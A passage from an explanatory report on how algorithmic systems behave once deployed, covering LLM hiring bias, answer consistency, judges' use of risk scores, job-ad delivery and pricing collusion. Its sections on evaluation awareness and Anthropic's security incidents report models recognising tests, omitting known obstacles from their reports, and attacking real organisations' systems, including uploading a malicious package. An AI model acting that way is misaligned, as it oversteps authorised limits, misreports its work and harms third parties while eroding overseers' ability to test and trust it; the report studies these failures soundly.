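This moves *v* to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along *u* and doesn't change it in any other direction. If Black candidates average 2 along the race direction and white candidates average 6 (the numbers are invented), résumés at 3 and 5 both move to 4. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the résumés apart. Karvonen and Marks made this change at every layer of the model and every position in the text, for race and gender together.

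The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5 points across four open-weight models and every prompt tested. The method also worked on anonymised résumés in which the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college, or Emory. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

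So some properties can be made to carry over between settings, at least across the companies and prompts in this experiment. But an employer who rents a commercial model usually can't access its activations, so the provider would have to make the change. Someone also has to know which attribute to neutralise. The method did nothing about age or disability because nobody had looked for the directions that represent them.

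### Do other hiring studies agree?

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found bias in the same direction in a much larger study, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. The candidate profiles, built from public labour-market data, listed qualifications, sex, race and disability status. Among the 20 models trained to follow instructions, women were 13 per cent more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8 per cent more likely than white ones, and disabled candidates were 6 per cent less likely than non-disabled ones. These are relative figures, so if 40 per cent of men were selected, about 45 per cent of women would be.

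Human employers discriminate differently from the models. In the earlier field experiments that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, Black candidates received 32 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white ones, disabled candidates 41 per cent fewer, and women 4 per cent more than men. An employer who switches from people to a model may therefore reduce some kinds of discrimination and increase another. The sizes of the human and model effects are only roughly comparable, because the employers answered real applications and the models judged constructed profiles.

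Wang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to alignment training, the stage at which developers train a model to follow instructions and human preferences. In ten pairs of models before and after this stage, the advantage for women grew by 396 per cent, the advantage for Black candidates by 413 per cent and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152 per cent. These percentages are large partly because the models barely responded to demographics or qualifications before alignment training. The weight they gave to qualifications also grew, by 235 to 352 per cent, so some of the growth in bias probably comes from models starting to respond to the profile. That can't explain why disability moved in the opposite direction from race and gender. In the one model family with fully open training data, the researchers found that the data covered disability less than race or gender, especially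 in texts that argue for equal treatment.

The models also marked down women, Black candidates and disabled candidates further when a profile left out work experience. An application form that makes work history optional could therefore produce different gaps between groups than a form that requires it.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the job ad rather than the candidate's qualifications in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They asked six small open-weight models to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. When the ad used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", ratings averaged 6.72 for women and 6.85 for men. When it used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", they averaged 7.53 for women and 7.11 for men. Only the increase for women was too large to put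 down to chance.

For race, they compared ads that welcomed under-represented candidates with ads for the same jobs that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities:

| Candidate | Inclusive wording | Exclusionary wording | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |

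Non-white candidates' scores fell further than white candidates' under the exclusionary wording, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty. But white candidates had the lowest average under both wordings, so in these figures the exclusionary ads mostly removed an advantage that the inclusive ads had given everyone else. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, found that cutting diversity language made little difference. The studies used different models, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's race outright instead of hinting at it with a name. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

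The Indian study's results differ more sharply, since most of its models favoured men. The share of women among each model's recommendations ranged from 1.4 per cent for Ministral to 87.3 per cent for Gemma. About 2 per cent of the ads openly specified a man or a woman, and the models largely complied. The models had to choose between two people identified only by sex, which may push a model towards stereotypes about the job. A model given a full résumé has other information to use. The studies also differ in country, model size and the form of the answer, so the disagreement can't be attributed to any single difference. An employer can't assume that its own tool is biased even in the same direction as the models in a published study.

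### Right once and right every time

Language models may also answer the same question differently each time, because their software usually picks each word partly at random. If a model accepts one résumé and rejects an identical one with a different name, the cause may be the name or chance, so these experiments need many pairs. Kitahara and Yamaguchi turned off this randomness, which most deployers don't do.

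Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this inconsistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. Their test has 136 families of four closely related questions, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The usual headline figure is the share of single tries that are right. The stricter figure is the chance that a model gets all four questions right on four tries each, 16 answers in all. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four tries drawn from those six are all correct is

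C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from *c*. The score for a family is the product of this figure over its four questions. A model that makes one mistake in the 24 tries on a family has a single-try accuracy of 96 per cent, but its family score is only 5/15, or one third.

The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries and averaged 85.8 per cent on a stricter measure that required every answer to be right. Small differences between models grew on the stricter measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 behind GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

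GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable of the 18 models, gave nearly the same result on every repeat. Its score fell only from 97.8 to 97.5 per cent when it had to answer one question correctly four times, but it fell to 92.4 per cent when it had to do so for all four versions. Its remaining inconsistency came mostly from differences between versions of the question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 tries on that version, but only 11 on the other three combined. A tester who happened to use one of those three would have seen almost no problem.

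A deployer's settings also affect the score. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 80.5 per cent when it reasoned at length before answering and 63.1 per cent when it reasoned only a little, which is cheaper.

These scores aren't error rates for everyday work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the best nine models scored 83 to 97 per cent on the strict measure for text-only questions. People answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions in the final set correctly, though nobody tested them 16 times over. Still, a company that goes ahead after one good answer to one phrasing has learned much less about the model than it probably thinks.

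### When a model recognises a test

A test is also a setting, and a model can sometimes recognize that someone is testing it. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, may change how the model behaves. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it thought they were testing it.

Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1 per cent of the cases that look like tests and in 10 per cent of the cases that don't. A laboratory would find a rate of 1 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because the model's output depends on its input and an artificial test may look different from real work.

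The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a technical report, with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. According to its highlights, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but they more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

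Those similar scores could mean that the new Astra behaves about as well as the old one, or that it behaves worse in use but recognises more of the tests. Mowshowitz takes the more pessimistic view, partly because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. A good score is weaker evidence when a model recognises more of the tests, even though recognition doesn't prove that its behaviour changes.

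OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it is permitted to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On 9 September the company updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The caution would apply even to a model that could not recognise tests, because a model with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

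### Security tests on the real internet

A model can also mistake real life for a test, as happened in cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic ran on its Claude models. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in an assessment published in September. In each exercise, the model had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. They were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

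The models handled the evidence differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead with it significantly less often. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It later corrected this mistake and stopped, but in most replays it carried on.

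In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Yet when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The surrounding text also affected how it interpreted that evidence. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to see the same computer outputs as signs of a real system when shown them one at a time, without the earlier context.

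In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed those targets were simulated. By September, it thought it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. It now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The hiring experiments, which used a much more ordinary task, also suggest that a model's written reasoning is weak evidence.

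Anthropic considers the behaviour in these incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack a computer, and it found no attempt to conceal what had happened. But a correct description of the setting might not have prevented them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

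Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since built such an exercise, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic is cautious about applying those rates to real use, because the models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, as they were in this exercise.

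## How do the people who use a system change its results?

A score affects people only when somebody acts on it, so the organisation and its staff can change the results. The organisation decides which scores call for action, how many cases its staff can take on and when they may depart from the score. What staff do may also depend on how they see the output, for example as a number or a label, and on which mistakes they know could get them into trouble.

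### Thresholds, capacity and overrides

Suppose two welfare offices use the same model, and each receives 1,000 applications, 70 of which have a real problem (the numbers are invented). Both investigate the highest-scoring applications first, but one has enough staff to investigate 50 applications and the other can investigate 200. The top 50 include 30 with a real problem, and the next 150 include another 25.

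| | Office that investigates 50 | Office that investigates 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems found, out of 70 | 30 | 55 |
| Blameless applicants investigated, out of 930 | 20 | 145 |
| Share of investigations that find a problem | 60% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 16% |

An auditor at the small office would find that the tool is fairly precise but misses more than half of the problems. An auditor at the large office would find the same tool thorough, but most of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong.

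Each office set its threshold according to its staffing. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that thresholds can be based on a budget like this, or on weighing false alarms against missed cases. A threshold that depends on staffing also changes with the workload. If applications double in January, the small office can investigate only the top 2.5 per cent of them, and it will not investigate some people whose scores would have led to an investigation in December.

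Suppose caseworkers in the large office may override the model, and they dismiss 40 of the 200 flags after a quick look at the files. If they choose at random, they will on average dismiss 11 real problems and spare 29 blameless applicants an investigation. The remaining investigations will find problems at the same rate as before. Overrides raise that rate only if staff can tell correct flags from mistaken ones, which usually requires information the model doesn't have.

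The way the software presents a score also affects decisions. In Kentucky, court officers told judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, but not the defendant's point score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compared defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate, at a time when the official recommendation was the same for both. The "low" label made judges 9.9 percentage points more likely to release a defendant without requiring money.

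### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Much of the field evidence on how people use scores comes from American courts. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. Judges use the score when deciding whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. From March 2011, the score was based on 12 yes-or-no questions, which McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

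In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants scored as low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. About 90 per cent of cases qualified, although judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 per cent. The legislature made a policy choice to recommend it for scores below 14 points, since recommending it only below 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

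Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason over the phone, and they often did. "Flight risk" was a sufficient reason. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the share of defendants released would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only 4. The Intercept (2020) reports that a separate 2018 study by Stevenson, which tracked Kentucky's release rates over time, found an early rise of 13 points in release without bail. This rise is probably larger than the 4-point one because some of these defendants would previously have paid bail and been released anyway.

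Albright tested whether the recommendation had an effect apart from the prediction behind it. Her data covered about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. She left out offences for which police had to stop making arrests under the same law, since that change could have altered the mix of defendants. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a starting rate of 31 per cent.

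In a narrower comparison of defendants close to the cut-off, those just below 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail after the law took effect than those just above it. The labels "moderate" and "high" and differences in criminal record explain part of that gap, but both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40 per cent on the 16 per cent rate among defendants who scored 14. Before the law, however, judges did not have to consider risk levels, and Albright estimates that they used them in about 80 per cent of cases. After adjusting for the cases in which they did not, she estimates that the recommendation alone made these borderline defendants 30 to 40 per cent more likely to avoid money bail.

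### Which mistakes staff are blamed for

Albright argues that recommendations can change judges' decisions, even when judges already have the predictions, because judges worry about blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can show that a person the judge jailed would have behaved well. Jailing someone unnecessarily still harms the defendant. McKay describes a Kentucky man who could not afford bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

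Albright sets this out as a simple model. Let *p* be the chance of misconduct if the judge releases the defendant without money bail, and *M* the cost to the judge's reputation if misconduct follows. Let *q* be the chance that a defendant who is asked for money stays in jail, and *D* the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge requires money bail when

*qD* < *pM*

If *q* is 0.5, *D* is 1 and *M* is 4 (invented values), the judge requires money from anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 12.5 per cent. A recommendation to release lets the judge blame the legislature if the defendant commits misconduct. If that halves *M*, the cut-off rises to 25 per cent. A defendant whose estimated risk is still 20 per cent now goes home without paying.

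One group of cases gives this account some support. For people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the label "low risk" gave the judge no new information, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 points. That makes it hard to argue that the recommendation worked only by passing on information. It is weaker evidence that blame was the reason, because Albright did not measure blame directly and judges may have deferred to the legislature. A recommendation from a software vendor carries less authority than a state law, so it might change fewer decisions.

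The uniform recommendation also had unequal effects. An earlier version of Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two groups had received similar treatment at low and moderate risk levels. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because their risk scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

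The recommendation had less effect for Black defendants mostly because the judges who saw more of them responded less to it, whatever the defendant's race. Once Albright allowed for this, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A test of the score would not have revealed this gap, and an investigation that looked for unequal treatment by each judge might not have either.

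### Sentencing in Virginia and a trial in Wisconsin

Virginia gave judges risk scores for use in felony sentencing. The aim was to reduce the prison population, and judges had explicit instructions to that effect, according to the abstract of a lecture by Stevenson, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no detectable fall in imprisonment or gain in public safety.

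Part of the reason is that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They were lenient towards young defendants, who reoffend more often but whom courts have long treated as less blameworthy. This leniency may serve a goal that the score leaves out, though a researcher who counts only reoffending would record it as a mistake. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, found that Virginia judges also varied greatly in how they used the tool and were divided in their attitudes to it.

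Kentucky and Virginia introduced their policies across the whole state, so researchers had to estimate what would have happened without them. Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised trial, in which the court received the Public Safety Assessment, a score that adds up points for nine risk factors, only in randomly chosen cases. Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, published in 2023. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. There was only suggestive evidence that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men rated as risky.

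*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, a 2025 follow-up by Ben-Michael, Imai and others, used the same trial to test whether the score made bail decisions more accurate. The score did not significantly improve accuracy, and replacing the judge with the algorithm would have reduced it.

### Following a biased recommendation

The judges in these studies often ignored the algorithm, but people can also rely on one too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested for it in hiring. They had 528 Americans, recruited online, choose candidates for 16 jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all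 four equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

Since participants had to pick three, an attentive one would always end up with two candidates from one group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often white candidates were the majority. They also controlled the recommendations, which looked like the output of an AI tool. The moderate bias copied the preferences of three real language models used for ranking text, which favoured white men, unlike the chat models that Karvonen and Marks tested. For high-status jobs, the results were:

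| Recommendations shown | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that participants picked a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Non-white candidates only | 0% | 9% |

People with no overall preference adopted the tool's preference almost exactly. They resisted slightly when the tool was completely biased, but even participants who rated its recommendations as poor made different choices after seeing them.

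These figures make human reviewers look worse than the experiment justifies. The candidates were equally qualified, so following the tool did not mean choosing weaker ones, and no résumé contained evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Participants were not professional recruiters and had no stake in the result. A moderate bias was also hard for them to notice, because a tool that prefers white candidates 74 per cent of the time can still produce a perfectly balanced screen. Someone would have to compare many decisions to detect the bias, and employers don't usually give that job to the people who review résumés.

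Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. They report that taking the test first could increase the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype by 13 per cent. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so employers should not count on it.

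### Does human review correct errors?

Many organisations answer worries about algorithms by promising that a person makes the final decision. In a 2024 survey that Wilson and colleagues cite, only 21 per cent of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. Governments make the same promise. Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. European law also requires it for some systems.

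Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and their overrides often introduce new errors. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts responsibility onto front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before both go to public review.

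The most direct test of overrides supports much of this. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation. The study needed new methods to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. It found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random, like those of the caseworkers who dismissed 40 flags at random.

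But the other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that it lacked, and to react less to dramatic recent events. The judge in the Dane County follow-up also outperformed the algorithm. The two studies differ in court, score and method, so they don't show how often human review succeeds in general, but they do show that human judgment doesn't always make an algorithm's decisions worse.

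Perhaps the best evidence for human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software show some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike Wilson's participants, these workers had information to check the scores against, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records.

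Review therefore seems most useful for catching errors that show up in the individual case, if the reviewer has independent information and time to use it. Many reviewers have neither, and American pretrial hearings last only two to five minutes, as Esthappan (2025) notes in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. Legara and colleagues, who worked on the two school projects described earlier, add that reviewers need clear authority to override and somewhere to send the people they are worried about, and warn that human review otherwise "becomes nominal". To catch a bias like the one in Wilson's experiment, an organisation has to collect the decisions, including the overrides, and compare them by group.

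### Evaluating the use of a prediction

If staff can ignore an accurate score or follow an inaccurate one, the score's accuracy is weak evidence of whether using it helps. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat the introduction of a prediction as a change of policy, and compare what happens to people under that policy with what would have happened without it. Without the prediction, decisions would usually follow some other rule. A housing office that drops its risk score, for example, will probably go back to priority categories or first come, first served, which may be better or worse.

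This reasoning also affects whom a system should select. Suppose a court can send one extra reminder about a hearing (the numbers are again invented). Defendant A has a 60 per cent chance of missing the hearing, which a reminder would cut to 55. Defendant B has a 30 per cent chance, which it would cut to 10. A perfectly accurate risk score would rank A first, but sending reminders to people like B would prevent four times as many missed hearings. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the risk score ranks people by *E*[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without help for someone with recorded facts *X*. The court would do better to rank them by *E*[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*], the expected difference help would make.

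Liu and colleagues accept that an office may have good reasons to put the neediest first, even when help benefits them less than it would others. They also accept that effects are harder to estimate than risks. Past records show what happened to each person after the decision someone made, but not what would have happened after the other one. If a judge released people partly because of how they behaved in court, and nobody recorded that behavior, comparing released and detained defendants will be misleading. Random assignment avoids this problem, but it can take years.

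The field results cited here are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a programme that used data to guide student advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts appeared to have little or no effect on students. In another trial, employment caseworkers largely ignored software recommendations about which programme would suit each jobseeker.

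Such results can also go out of date. In a 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia appeared to use the risk scores less over time. In Kentucky, more than half of the initial rise in release without bail had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

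## How do markets and feedback change what a system does?

A system's results also depend on people outside the organisation that runs it. Other advertisers can outbid an employer for the attention of the people it wants to reach, and a petrol station's competitor can install its own pricing software. A system can also change the data that its developers later use to retrain it. In each case, the results change even if the deployer does nothing differently.

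### Who sees a job advertisement

Each time someone opens a page on Facebook, advertisers compete for ad space in an automatic auction. The ad with the highest "total value" wins. This value combines the advertiser's bid with Facebook's predictions of how people will respond to the ad. Suppose a careers website bids 20 cents a click for everyone, while a clothing shop bids 15 cents for men and 25 cents for women. If people are equally likely to click on either ad, the careers website reaches all the men and none of the women, although it asked to reach both.

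Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found a milder version of this pattern in a real campaign. They ran an ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 191 countries, aimed at all adults. Facebook showed it to over 20 per cent more men than women. The gap in how often the ad appeared was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men saw it 45 per cent more often than women.

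Women may have seen the ad less often than men because they were more expensive to advertise to. Lambrecht and Tucker found that the bids Facebook recommended to advertisers were about 5 cents higher for women, against an overall average of 45 cents. Shops may pay more to reach women because they are more likely to buy. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who did so to put something in their basket. It is unlikely that Facebook's algorithm had learned that women were less interested in the ad, because women who saw it clicked on it more often than men did (0.167 against 0.131 per cent of views). Women also used Facebook at least as much as men, and the gap in who saw the ad was not related to women's education or employment in each country.

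The careers website paid almost exactly the same per click for men and women, but this is consistent with the explanation because it had set the same maximum bid for both and would have lost the more expensive auctions. Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the auctions and call their evidence on prices "suggestive rather than conclusive". Men also saw a similar ad more often than women on Google's display network, Twitter and Instagram. On Instagram, men were more likely to click, so prices may not be the whole explanation there.

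Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect of ad budgets more directly. They ran identical ads targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 per cent of the people who saw the ads at very low budgets and under 45 per cent at high ones. An employer could change the mix of people who see its job ad simply by spending less.

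### The platform's own predictions

Facebook's ad auction depends on both prices and Facebook's predictions of who will find an ad relevant. To isolate the effect of those predictions, Ali and colleagues advertised 11 types of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. The ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, so any difference between their audiences had to come from their content and how Facebook's software processed it. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi driver jobs.

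Facebook does not report the race of an ad's audience. Ali and colleagues therefore built the target audience from North Carolina voter records, choosing white voters from some areas and Black voters from others. They then estimated the racial mix from where people saw the ads. About a tenth of the views came from outside those areas, so the racial figures are less exact than those for gender.

Another experiment suggests that Facebook classified images automatically and chose the audience accordingly. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine images 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw only a white square and could not react to the pictures. Among all American adults, the invisible masculine images still reached an audience that was about 60 per cent male, against about 45 per cent for the feminine ones. The visible versions gave much the same results.

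A platform might answer that it is only matching jobs to people with the right qualifications, which American law can allow. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested that defence by running pairs of ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ by gender. For example, delivering pizza for Domino's requires much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but most Domino's drivers are men and most Instacart drivers are women. If qualifications explained who saw the ads, both ads should have reached a similar mix of men and women. On Facebook they found a gender skew that qualifications could not justify, while on LinkedIn they found none. LinkedIn may still have had such a skew, which is harder to measure there because LinkedIn does not report an audience's gender.

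By the time of these studies, Facebook had settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting job, housing and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. This addressed discrimination by advertisers, but the skew that Ali and colleagues measured arose under neutral targeting, and Imana and colleagues still found a skew in 2021. A ban on targeting by gender also prevents advertisers from evening out the numbers by running separate campaigns for men and women. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the ad. They suggest that platforms should offer to balance the audience for advertisers. The figures from 2019 and 2021 show that delivery systems can skew who sees an ad, but they are too old to show how large the skew is now.

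Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the code would not have explained why fewer women saw the careers ad. A regulator would have found an algorithm designed to keep advertisers' costs down, but would also have needed to know what the clothing shops were bidding.

### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

A pricing algorithm's results depend even more directly on competitors, because its profit from any price depends on what they charge. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers, each using a simple learning method called Q-learning. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

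Each algorithm keeps a table of how profitable it expects each price to be in each situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices both sellers had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, that gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The algorithm starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the price with the highest entry. After every choice, it updates one entry:

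new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*π* + *δ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price it chose, *π* the profit it earned and *s′* the situation that followed. The "max" term is the highest entry for *s′*. The learning rate *α* sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and *δ* sets how much future profit counts compared with profit now.

The last term makes high prices possible. Suppose each seller earns 5 per period at a high price (the numbers are again invented). A seller that cuts its price earns 7 at once, but its rival then cuts too, and the first seller earns 3 and then 4 before both return to the high price. With *δ* at 0.95, the value in Calvano's simulations, those three periods are worth 13.5 to a seller that cuts and 14.3 to one that doesn't, so the cut doesn't pay. With *δ* at 0.35, they are worth 8.5 with the cut and 7.4 without it, so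 the cut pays. An algorithm that tries both options often enough will end up with table entries that reflect this difference.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

where competitive profit is what the sellers earn in a single round if neither can gain by changing its own price, and monopoly profit is what they would earn if one owner set both prices. Δ ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. The algorithms usually answered a price cut with a temporary cut of their own and then gradually went back to high prices. Collusion weakened with three or four sellers, but remained substantial.

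High prices alone don't prove collusion, since badly trained algorithms might also miss profitable price cuts. Calvano and colleagues therefore tested cases where punishing a price cut could not work. When they lowered *δ*, the weight the algorithms put on future profits, to 0.35, the profit gain Δ fell from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent. Δ was also low when the algorithms could not remember past prices. The coarse set of available prices could account for about 12 percentage points of what remained. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

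The algorithms learned slowly, however. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the algorithms took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That would be about 590 days if prices changed every minute, or more than 2,000 years if they changed once a day. The researchers note that prices began to rise much earlier, but describe the time scale as an open issue.

### German petrol stations

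German petrol stations offer a rare chance to look for the same effect in a real market. They must report price changes to a public authority in real time, and pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied prices at every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

No public list showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures, such as the number of price changes a day and the speed of its response to a rival, changed abruptly within four weeks. Most of these changes came in mid-2017. A well-run station might both adopt early and earn more for other reasons, so the researchers used adoption across the station's brand to predict its own adoption. They assumed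 that a head office's decision to support the software affects a station's costs of adopting it but is unrelated to the quality of the station's manager.

In places with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins were about 38 per cent, or 3.2 cents a litre, higher than where neither had. Stations with no local competitor saw no significant change, which suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition rather than by forecasting demand better.

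Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, which is consistent with slow learning. By then, stations were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price if its rival will match the cut within minutes.

Some of the estimates changed between versions of the study. The 2021 version classed about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average increase in margins at 9 per cent. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by two of the researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), summarises the version accepted for publication, which used slightly different measures. That version classed about 20 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average increase at 15 per cent. In markets with two or three stations, all of which had adopted, the increase was almost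 40 per cent. The published version (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) retains the main finding that margins in these small markets rise only if all the stations adopt.

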